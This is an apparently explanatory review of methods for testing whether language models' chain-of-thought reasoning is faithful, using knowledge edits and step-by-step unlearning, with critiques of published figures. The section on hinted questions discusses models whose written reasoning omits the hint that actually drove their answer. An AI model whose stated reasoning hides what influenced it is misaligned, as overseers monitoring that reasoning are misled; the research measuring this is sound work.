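ROME and MEMIT can edit only fact triples, so this test works only for steps that state a fact about a clear subject. This rules out plans ("First I need to find the tallest building") and inferences ("So the answer must be the UAE"), as well as sums. But the subject can be a description, such as "the tallest building in the world". He and colleagues also edit this first fact in the example, changing the building to the Eiffel Tower, so the correct answer to the full question becomes France.

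Some reasoning steps contain more than one fact. "Dubai, where the Burj Khalifa stands, is in the UAE" states that the building is in Dubai and that Dubai is in the UAE. Editing the building's country changes neither fact, so a model can still combine them to conclude that the building is in the UAE. Researchers call the other changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. If the Burj Khalifa were in Spain, for example, its city, continent and local currency would also be different. An experimenter could edit those facts too, but would then no longer be testing a single step.

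Tutek and colleagues tried ROME and MEMIT for testing reasoning steps but decided against both because the methods require structured input and handle paraphrases poorly. They chose unlearning instead because it can work on the text of a step as the model wrote it.

### Two-hop questions after an edit

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether editing a fact in a model also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

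Zhong and colleagues took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall each fact separately. They used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question for each chain. They then replaced one or more facts in the chain with false ones that led to a different final answer. They counted a chain as correct if the model answered any of the three versions correctly. Their main experiments used 3,000 chains and edited the facts of one chain at a time.

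| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Full question, direct answer | Full question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT edits, the model recalled nearly every new fact but gave the right direct answer to only 7% of the questions that depended on those facts. On a second set of questions, built from real changes in the world between 2021 and 2023, ROME's edits succeeded on every fact, but the edited model gave the right direct answer to only 0.3% of the full questions.

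Before any edit, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the full questions, even though Zhong and colleagues had selected only chains in which it knew every fact. If an edited model fails a question that the unedited model also failed, the failure is no evidence about the edit, so step 1 of the procedure removes those questions.

Written reasoning helped most on the shortest chains. On two-hop questions, GPT-J answered 37.3% correctly after ROME edits when it reasoned in writing, compared with 39.5% before any edit. On three-hop questions, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 10.0%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a larger drop on two-hop questions in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, from 48.9% to 33.8%, but ROME still did much better on these than on longer chains. This fits the third row of the table of interpretations. Once the model has written out the subject's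 name, it only has to recall one edited fact, which it does well after a ROME edit.

### First-hop and second-hop edits

The MQuAKE averages combine edits to different parts of a chain. He and colleagues separated these edits, using 240 two-hop questions where the edit changed the first fact and 359 where it changed the second. They applied ROME to GPT-J at one of four layers and put eight short question-and-answer pairs before each question so the model would answer directly.

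| Edited layer | First fact edited: recalled alone | First fact edited: two-hop answer | Second fact edited: recalled alone | Second fact edited: two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

The step about the Burj Khalifa's location is the second hop in the running example. Editing such a fact at layer 5, the layer ROME normally uses in GPT-J, worked on four out of five single questions but changed the two-hop answer as intended in only one out of 25 cases.

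He and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. The two-hop question doesn't name the Burj Khalifa, so the model first has to identify the tallest building, and it may do so only after layer 5. By then, the edited matrix in layer 5 has already run without processing the Burj Khalifa, and higher layers supply the old location. An edit to the first hop may instead take effect too late. If the model identifies the Eiffel Tower as the tallest building only at layer 20, few layers remain in which it could retrieve France. Earlier work calls this "hopping too late".

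The raw figures exaggerate part of this pattern because edits at layer 20 often failed on the single fact as well. The fall from 28.3% to 3.3% for first-hop edits therefore does not come from layer order alone. ROME's change takes effect to the extent that the subject's key resembles the key used in the edit, and the average similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Dividing each two-hop score by the score on the edited fact alone roughly corrects for this. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits and rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits. The trends are still opposite, as the layer-order account predicts.

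After second-hop edits at layer 5, the model named the correct intermediate entity only 74.9% of the time. Some two-hop answers must have failed because the model got this entity wrong, but those failures cannot explain most of the gap between 79.7% and 3.9%.

### Evidence for the order of the layers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two hops inside unedited GPT-J using the logit lens. This technique applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. At the last token of two-hop questions, the intermediate entity was most prominent in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. For questions that included the entity's name, the entity had no such peak before the answer appeared.

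Zhang and colleagues then altered the hidden states so that the logit lens no longer showed the intermediate entity. In layers 17 to 19, this made the final answer less likely, whereas suppressing an unrelated token had no clear effect. A similar experiment on MLP outputs suggested an effect in layers 17 to 21. That evidence is weaker because they measured the effect at the altered layer, not in the model's final output.

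Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found a similar order in newer models. In one example, the model must name the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. At the prompt's last token, they replaced the representation of France with one of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such patches produced the expected answer in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Llama answered a two-hop question correctly, they could detect the intermediate entity at the last token in 68% of cases, starting at layer 13 on average. In one group of questions, where Llama could recall both facts but never successfully combined the second with any first hop, they detected the entity in only 18% of cases, and on average not before layer 21.

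The most direct evidence comes from edits. Zhang and colleagues used PMET, a method related to MEMIT, to edit one fact in each two-hop chain in GPT-J. After edits to the first fact, the model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% before. Accuracy can rise because the edited chain leads through a different entity to a different answer. After edits to the second fact, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 2.9%. In a larger set that included longer chains, when the edited facts came late in the chain, GPT-J gave the original answer to 44.3% of the questions before the edits and 41.9% after.

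### How much an unchanged answer reveals

He and colleagues don't report what percentage of the two-hop questions GPT-J answered correctly before their edits. In a separate analysis of first-hop edits, they count 121 correct answers from the unedited model and 85 after an edit at layer 5. If these are out of 240 questions, the baseline was about 50%, close to the 50.6% that Zhang and colleagues found. But 85 out of 240 would be 35%, which doesn't match the 28.3% in the main results, so the counts may refer to a different set of questions.

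The baselines from Zhang and colleagues can stand in for the missing ones, since both groups drew their questions from MQuAKE and edited the same model. This allows a rough estimate of what an experimenter learns when an edit fails to produce the new answer. Assume that every correct direct answer before the edit had depended on the stored second fact. An edit at layer 5 then produced the new answer in about

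$$\frac{3.9}{41.7} \approx 9\%$$

of the cases where it should have done so, and failed in the other 91%. If the answer had not depended on the fact, the edit would fail in practically all cases. For an experimenter who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, the probability that the fact was unused after a failed edit is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.91} \approx 52\%$$

which is hardly any change from 50%. The assumption that all correct answers used the fact may be wrong. If only half did, the edit succeeded in about 19% of the relevant cases, and the probability becomes 55%. First-hop edits at layer 5 are more informative. With the baseline of 50.6%, they succeed in about 56% of cases, and a failure would raise the probability from 50% to 69%.

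So an unchanged answer after an edit to the Burj Khalifa's location is very weak evidence that the model didn't use the location. The check on the single fact in step 4 does not solve this problem, because most of these edits pass that check.

Newer models show the same asymmetry. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used AlphaEdit on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 30% to 58% of two-hop questions correctly after first-hop edits, but 6% to 12% after second-hop edits. In a larger sample of questions that depend on an edited first hop, the models edited with AlphaEdit answered 46% to 53% correctly, nearly as many as the 51% to 54% that the unedited models answered correctly with their original facts. A first-hop edit with a method like this can therefore be a reasonable test, at least on questions that the model could answer before the edit.

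### Fine-tuning has the opposite problem

The layer-order problem affects methods that edit a subject's representation in early layers. After Shi fine-tuned the same models on a new fact, they correctly answered 81% to 89% of questions that ended in the edited fact, but only about 30% of those where it came first.

Patching experiments suggest that the model fails because it starts the second hop from the wrong entity, although it can still carry out that hop. For example, after a model has learned that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it should be able to name the head of state of that person's country. But the hidden state at "the country of citizenship of" that person was no closer to the model's usual representation of Japan than before the training. When Shi replaced this hidden state with the usual representation of the new country, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21% and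 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Substituting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

The high score on questions that end in the edited fact is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the correct answer is the word the model was trained to say. On questions where that word was only an intermediate step, it made up 25% to 56% of the wrong answers. For example, a model might give "Japan" as the name of a head of state. A model fine-tuned to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain may therefore answer "Spain" when asked which country has the tallest building, without first identifying that building as the Burj Khalifa. Asking for the country of the second-tallest building would help to detect this.

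ROME can cause a milder form of the same error. In counts from He and colleagues, ignoring the edited intermediate entity as a possible output raised the number of correct two-hop answers from 85 to 121 after an edit at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 in the unedited model.

### Edits designed for chained questions

A single layer may be too early for some questions and too late for others, so one remedy is to edit several. He and colleagues wrote the same fact into six layers of GPT-J between layers 5 and 20. Second-hop edits then produced the right two-hop answer in 39.8% of cases, ten times as often as an edit at layer 5 alone. First-hop edits did slightly worse than before, at 23.3%. But the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0. A model damaged this badly might place any tall building in Spain, so its answer would no longer clearly show whether it had used the edited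 location of the Burj Khalifa.

Zhang and colleagues developed IFMET, which makes two edits. The first changes early MLP layers with an ordinary prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". The second changes deeper layers with a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions where the edited facts came late, direct answers were correct 33.4% of the time with IFMET and 6.5% with PMET.

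Ablations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that depth is only part of the problem. In a smaller sample, PMET scored 15.9% on multi-hop questions and IFMET scored 28.4%. Editing the deeper layers with ordinary single-hop prompts scored 17.7%, and editing only early layers with two-hop prompts scored 15.1%. The edit apparently has to be in the right layers and match the form in which the entity appears there. The model may represent a building it has inferred from a description differently from one that the prompt names.

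CaKE, the method of Yao and colleagues, trains the model on exercises that require it to use the new fact. In one exercise for teaching that a person is a citizen of Japan, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must identify the page that mentions that person's country. The training uses LoRA, which adjusts small matrices added to every layer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 57.3% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly after editing with CaKE, compared with 17.6% after editing with ROME and 27.0% before editing.

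Shi found that these gains depend on the kind of question. On questions where an edited first hop leads to a fact the model already knew, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning. It scored 29% to 31% on questions of this kind in the RippleEdits benchmark.

MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), compares a chained prompt with a version about a different subject to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and MLP layers contributes to the answer. It then trains LoRA matrices only in the components that the strongest connections involve. GPT-J answered 59.3% of multi-hop questions correctly after editing with MCircKE, compared with 56.3% with CaKE and 23.2% with ROME. MCircKE does not use CaKE's exercises, so practice on chained questions is not the only way to make an edited fact usable.

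These are clear improvements for someone who wants an up-to-date model, but they complicate a test of reasoning steps. The experimenter wants to know whether the model was using a fact before the edit, and a method that trains the model to use the fact may create the dependence the test is meant to detect. This risk is greatest with IFMET, if its two-hop prompt resembles the question under test. An edit that trains on "The country where the tallest building in the world is located is Spain" would guarantee the answer "Spain", so the answer wouldn't show whether the model had been using the fact.

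An experiment by Shi shows that rewriting a fact can change how well a model chains it with others, even if the fact itself stays the same. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains a model to produce the same hidden state for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person as for the name of the country. Applied to facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, it added no information but raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about them from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered accuracy to 57%.

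### Reasoning that rejects the edited fact

A model that reasons in writing can also detect that an edited fact conflicts with its other knowledge. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In one case, Vision-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, received a photograph of the Central Library of Mexico's national university and an edit stating that the building was Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the new fact, identified the library and rejected the edit.

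Huang and colleagues examined this mainly with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. They counted a success only if the answer matched the edit and a second model judged that the reasoning relied on it. Given a different photograph of the subject, Vision-R1 succeeded in 57.2% of cases when the photograph was compatible with the edit and in 10.8% when it contradicted the edit. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that writes no reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%.

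Huang and colleagues conclude that models reject edits because they can reason about the contradiction, but their results for Qwen2.5-VL complicate this. That model has no built-in training for reasoning, yet it rejected edits even more often, with edits succeeding at rates of 23.7% and 6.1%. A stronger ability to recognise images, or a weaker tendency to accept whatever the prompt states, might also explain the pattern.

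Changing the weights caused a different failure. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (a method that adds a second set of weights for edited facts), Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning in the correct format, so an experimenter would have no usable reasoning from after the edit to compare with the original. Scores based on teacher forcing did not reveal this, because they don't require the model to write its reasoning.

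Huang and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT. A text-only question includes no image to contradict the edit, but other stored facts could contradict it. A model might write that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain, recall that it is in Dubai, and correct itself. The final answer would be "the UAE", as before the edit, but the reasoning would show that the model had recalled the new fact and did not use it in the answer.

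### Using edits to grade other tests

Edits can also help researchers check whether a faithfulness test works, which is hard because nobody knows for certain which chains of thought are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create cases where the correct verdict should be known. They edit two copies of a model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. If one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other learns that she is a lawyer, both should answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

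To grade a test, they apply it to one copy with both explanations and check which one scores higher. Let $\bar{M}$ be that copy, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ its faithful explanation for question $i$, $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ the explanation that belongs to the other copy, and $F_{\bar{M}}$ the score that the test assigns. Over $n$ questions, the test's causal diagnosticity is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\big]$$

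where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect test scores 1, and one that ranks the explanations at random scores 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b-it, using questions about single facts, analogies, object counting and multi-hop reasoning. The table gives scores for four tests that corrupt a chain of thought, on two of the four tasks.

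| Test | Single facts, Qwen | Single facts, Gemma | Multi-hop, Qwen | Multi-hop, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

Replacing the chain with filler worked well in Qwen, but in Gemma it usually rated the wrong explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the only one of the seven tests that scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, but only five of those eight scores differed significantly from chance. On multi-hop questions, no test did significantly better than chance.

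Tests that give only a yes-or-no verdict scored far lower, in some cases below 0.01. This is partly because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and these tests often give both explanations the same verdict. Because of ties, guessing on these tests would score below 0.5.

The grades also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to each explanation, assuming that the faithful one should be more likely. It nearly always was for single facts, but less than half the time for analogies, where the edits had to replace well-known capitals. The labels in the analogy task and the grades based on them are therefore doubtful.

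For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava stated the new facts in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. This avoids the layer-order problem, since the model can read the new fact at any point. The known cause of the answer is then a sentence in the context, so the grades apply more directly to contextual faithfulness than to parametric faithfulness. When they repeated three of the tasks in Qwen with MEMIT, scores were lower overall but strongly correlated with the originals (0.90 to 0.96). They could not use MEMIT for the multi-hop task because its facts did not fit the required format. None of the seven tests changes the model's weights, so the study does not show how well tests based on editing or unlearning would score by the same standard.

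## Unlearning one reasoning step at a time

Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR) can test reasoning steps that don't fit the fact triples ROME and MEMIT require. The experimenter makes the model unlearn one step, then asks the original question again and checks whether the direct answer has changed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced FUR in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* and tried it on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

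### From a chain of thought to an unlearned step

The model first writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question and picks an answer letter with the chain in its context. It also answers the question directly, and the experimenter records the probability of each letter. FUR applies only if the two answers agree.

A program then splits the chain into sentences and drops any with fewer than two content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers), such as a bare list number. For each remaining sentence, the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the model against only that sentence's content words. In early trials, training against every word often damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning at all.

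For "The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE", the training data would consist of four pairs, each with a content word as the output and the text before it as the input. "The" leads to "Burj", "The Burj" to "Khalifa", "The Burj Khalifa is" to "located", and "The Burj Khalifa is located in the" to "UAE". Only the last pair includes the country. Unlearning the first two makes the model less likely to name the building, so the answer might change because this weakens the other reasoning step, which links the tallest building to the Burj Khalifa.

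The training changes only the second MLP matrix in every layer, the same matrix that ROME edits. FUR therefore doesn't depend on choosing a single layer, which was ROME's main weakness on two-hop questions. But FUR has no equivalent of the new object "Spain". An experimenter who edits a fact can predict what the new answer should be, whereas FUR counts any change of answer as a success.

### Negative preference optimisation

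The simplest way to unlearn a word is to reverse ordinary training and lower its log-probability step by step. This is called gradient ascent. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, the training never has a reason to stop, and it often ruins the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a limit on the loss. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to word $y$ after text $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the original model gives it. With $r$ as the ratio of the two, the loss is

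$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the average runs over the content words of the step. The loss approaches zero as the word becomes very unlikely, and it can't fall below that. Its slope with respect to the word's log-probability is

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

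At the start $r = 1$ and the slope is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. As $r$ shrinks, the slope shrinks too, so the training pushes less on words it has already made unlikely.

Tutek and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes this braking very gentle. The slope is still 0.97 when the word has become half as likely, and 0.77 when it has become a hundred times less likely. Most of the protection must therefore come from the short training and from a second term, which penalises changes to the model's other predictions:

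$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL term averages over the content words of four reasoning steps drawn at random from chains for other questions in the same dataset. Training makes five passes over the step being unlearned, and each pass updates the weights once. The KL term does not affect the first update, because the model is still identical to the original at that point.

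### Efficacy and specificity

Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the step. If $p_M(r_i)$ is the probability of step $r_i$ in the original model $M$, and $M^{(i)*}$ is the model after unlearning that step, then

$$E^{(i)} = 1 - \frac{p_{M^{(i)*}}(r_i)}{p_M(r_i)}$$

Both probabilities are meant to be normalised for length, so that long sentences don't look less likely just because they contain more words. But for a step of $T$ tokens, the printed formula divides the product of the token probabilities by $T$, whereas the usual method takes the $T$-th root of the product. Dividing by $T$ doesn't affect efficacy, because $T$ cancels, so efficacy measures the relative fall in the probability of the whole sentence. If each of ten tokens becomes 10% less likely, the printed formula gives an efficacy of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and the usual one gives 10%.

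The published results fit a per-token average better than the probability of a whole sentence. Efficacy levels off at about 81% even in models so damaged that they change half of their answers to other questions, whereas the probability of a whole sentence would presumably fall by almost 100% in such models. Averaging over the five passes could also keep the figure down. It is therefore hard to tell from an efficacy of 40% how much the probability of any particular word fell.

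Specificity is the percentage of 20 other questions from the same dataset to which the model still gives its original answer. This measure can be too strict because some of those questions may require the unlearned knowledge. Tutek and colleagues noticed this with questions about sports, which share many facts. The measure can also be too lenient because the reported figures average over the five passes, and the model may be more degraded after the last one. To check general ability, they ran the MMLU knowledge test on models with unlearned steps from ten chains.

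For each model and dataset, they chose the learning rate that gave the highest efficacy while keeping specificity at about 95% or more, which allows about one answer in 20 to change. At these learning rates, average efficacy ranged from 11.0% for Phi-3 on TruthfulQA to 72.1% for Mistral on OpenBookQA. Specificity stayed between 94.8% and 99.5%, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

### The hard and soft scores

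The hard score applies to a whole chain. It is 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the direct answer $y$, and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,\exists\, r_i \text{ such that } y \neq y^{(i)*}\,\big]$$

The soft score applies to a single step and measures how much probability the original answer loses:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

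If the probability of "UAE" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after the model unlearns the sentence about the Burj Khalifa's location, that sentence has a soft score of 0.5. The score can be negative, because unlearning a step sometimes makes the original answer more likely.

A long chain has more chances to pass the hard test than a short one, which affects comparisons between models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of the chains from Llama-3-8B and 64.4% of those from Llama-3.2-3B. But the smaller model wrote 7.3 steps per chain on average and the larger one 4.4. The rates per step were much closer, at 19.8% and 23.8%.

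### How often answers changed

Tutek and colleagues used about 250 questions from each of five datasets to compare FUR with a test of the written text. In the text test, GPT-4o-mini inserted a mistake into one step at a time, and the target model answered with the altered chain in its context. Each cell gives the percentage of chains for which FUR changed the answer, followed by the percentage for which the inserted mistakes changed it.

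| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

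FUR changed more answers than the text test in 15 of the 20 combinations. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests of the text may therefore underestimate faithfulness, but this doesn't follow, because the two tests measure different kinds of dependence, and a model can rely on stored knowledge more often than on its own text. The text test was also mild. When asked whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Llama-3-8B wrote that being a skilled rapper doesn't make someone good at maths. The altered sentence described Eminem as a talented mathematician, but the rest of the chain was unchanged and still supported "No".

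The largest exception, Phi-3 on StrategyQA, probably reflects weak unlearning. Its average efficacy there was only 18.7%. In the trials to choose a learning rate, which used 30 questions per dataset, doubling the rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 raised the share of changed answers from 16.7% to 53.3%. It also lowered specificity from 97.6% to 92.8%, which was below the limit. The same trials for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA show how strongly the hard score depends on this choice:

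| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Chains with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.00001 | 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |

Efficacy and the hard score had a correlation of 0.889 across all models, datasets and learning rates in these trials. Tutek and colleagues read this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful and that more precise unlearning would reveal more faithful ones. But answers to other questions also change more often as the learning rate rises, so the correlation would appear even if many of the changes came from general damage. Efficacy also doesn't explain the differences between models. On ARC-Challenge, it was 71.5% for Mistral and 30.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama's answers changed far more often. Llama, the smaller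 model, may have given its original answers lower probability.

Unlearning a step can also change the answer for a trivial reason. Many chains end with a sentence like "The correct answer is C." If the program counts the letter as a content word, FUR trains the model not to write "C" after such a phrase, and the direct-answer prompt requires a letter after nearly the same words. In one chain that Tutek and colleagues examined, unlearning the step that stated the answer made that answer less likely. A changed answer is more informative when the unlearned step only supplies background knowledge.

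### The reasoning after unlearning

After unlearning a step, a model can also write a new chain of thought. In one OpenBookQA example, a single update moved all the probability from Llama-3-8B's original answer to two other options, and the new chain contained arguments against the original answer.

To see how common this is, Tutek and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the chains from before and after unlearning supported different answers. It found that they did in 66.7% to 94.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. But the sample included only cases where the model's answer had changed both when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. A new chain that leads to a new answer will usually support that answer, so these figures don't measure how often unlearning changes the reasoning in general. More surprisingly, in up to a third of the cases, the judge did not find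 that the new chain supported a different answer.

They conclude from the new chains that the model had used the unlearned steps internally. But the training directly discourages the model from writing the unlearned step again, so the text would change somewhat even if the original answer had never depended on that knowledge.

### Human ratings

Fifteen students with experience in language technology rated how strongly each of 100 steps supported the model's answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft score, which is meant to identify the steps that matter most to the model. Tutek and colleagues take this as further evidence that faithful reasoning and plausible reasoning are different.

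With 100 steps, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate. Only one person rated each step, and disagreement between raters would push the correlation towards zero. But the sample left out steps whose soft score was close to zero and included many with scores above 0.5, which should have made any real relationship easier to detect. The ratings therefore don't validate the soft score, but they don't refute it either, because people judge whether a sentence supports a conclusion, and a model may rely heavily on a fact that seems incidental to a reader.

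### Why the hard score is called a lower bound

If the answer doesn't change, the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may know a second way to reach the same answer, or the chain may not reflect how the model reached it. Because a chain that fails the test may still be faithful, Tutek and colleagues treat the percentage of chains that pass as a lower bound on the percentage that are faithful. This assumes that every chain that passes is faithful.

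This assumes, as Tutek and colleagues state, that every changed answer results from losing the knowledge in the step. Suppose 30 out of 100 chains are faithful and FUR detects 20 of them. If side effects of the training also change the answer for 15 of the other 70, FUR reports 35%, above the true 30%. Such side effects do occur. Unlearning a step also changed some answers to unrelated questions, which is why specificity was below 100%.

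The bound also depends on a generous definition that counts a chain as faithful if it has even one influential step, including when the other seven are irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues argue that a single faithful step shows that the chain captures the gist of the model's reasoning.

### What the direct answer leaves out

FUR measures only the direct answer, so it tests the use of stored knowledge but doesn't test whether the model uses the written step when it answers after reasoning.

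Tutek and colleagues apply the result to the reasoned answer as well by assuming that when the direct answer and the reasoned answer agree, the model reached both in the same way, so they exclude questions where the answers differ. But multiple-choice questions offer few options, and StrategyQA offers only "yes" and "no", so two different computations will often give the same answer.

The exclusion also removes the questions where writing out the reasoning made the most difference. Phi-3 answered 61% of the sports questions correctly without reasoning and 79% with it, so its answer must have changed on at least 18% of them. In every case that FUR can test, the model could reach its answer without writing out any reasoning. Such reasoning would count as unnecessary in a test that deletes the chain, though it may still accurately report what the model computed internally.

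The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it is slow. Sun and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes per question on an A100 processor, compared with 0.04 seconds to cut a chain short and ask for the answer again. The method would take much longer on reasoning models that write thousands of tokens. They also consider FUR a poor fit for mathematics and code, because a step like "5 + 3 = 8" consists of symbols that the model needs everywhere.

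Unlearning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, takes less memory than full training. On 30 questions from each of two datasets, it changed about as many answers as full training. In Llama-3.2-3B, it changed the answers to exactly the same questions at every matrix size. Tutek and colleagues suggest that the relevant knowledge takes up only a few directions in the weights. The same pattern could arise if the model was least certain about those questions.

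### Chains that leave out a hint

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B and its chain never acknowledges the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava found that three small models failed this test in at least 80% of cases. They then ran FUR on the failed chains. The table shows how many passed FUR when the hint came from the professor.

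| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 of 83 (65%) | 32 of 34 (94%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 28 (89%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 239 of 711 (34%) | 25 of 191 (13%) | 0 of 83 (0%) |

FUR and the hint test give different results for most of the Llama chains but the same result for most of the Gemma chains. The samples for Llama-3-8B are very small because the model often wrote an empty or broken chain after a hint. On ARC-Easy, only 28 of its 318 failed chains were suitable for FUR.

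The conflicting results can both be correct, because a chain can state knowledge that helped to produce the answer and still omit the decisive hint. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete and object to calling it unfaithful. But the omission is what matters to someone trying to catch a model acting on a hidden influence, and a chain can pass FUR without mentioning the hint.

The high pass rates may also have a simpler cause. The model chose all these answers only because of a hint, so almost any change to the weights may make it revert to the answer it would have given without one, and FUR counts every change of answer. Zaman and Srivastava took their learning rates from trials without hints, so the specificity checks don't rule this out.

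To test the written text of the same kind of chain, they separated the effect of the hint into two parts. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that the model writes for each. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

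The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the old chain. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but supplying the chain that the model wrote with the hint present. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the text of the chains carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. This is evidence of contextual faithfulness, which FUR can't provide.

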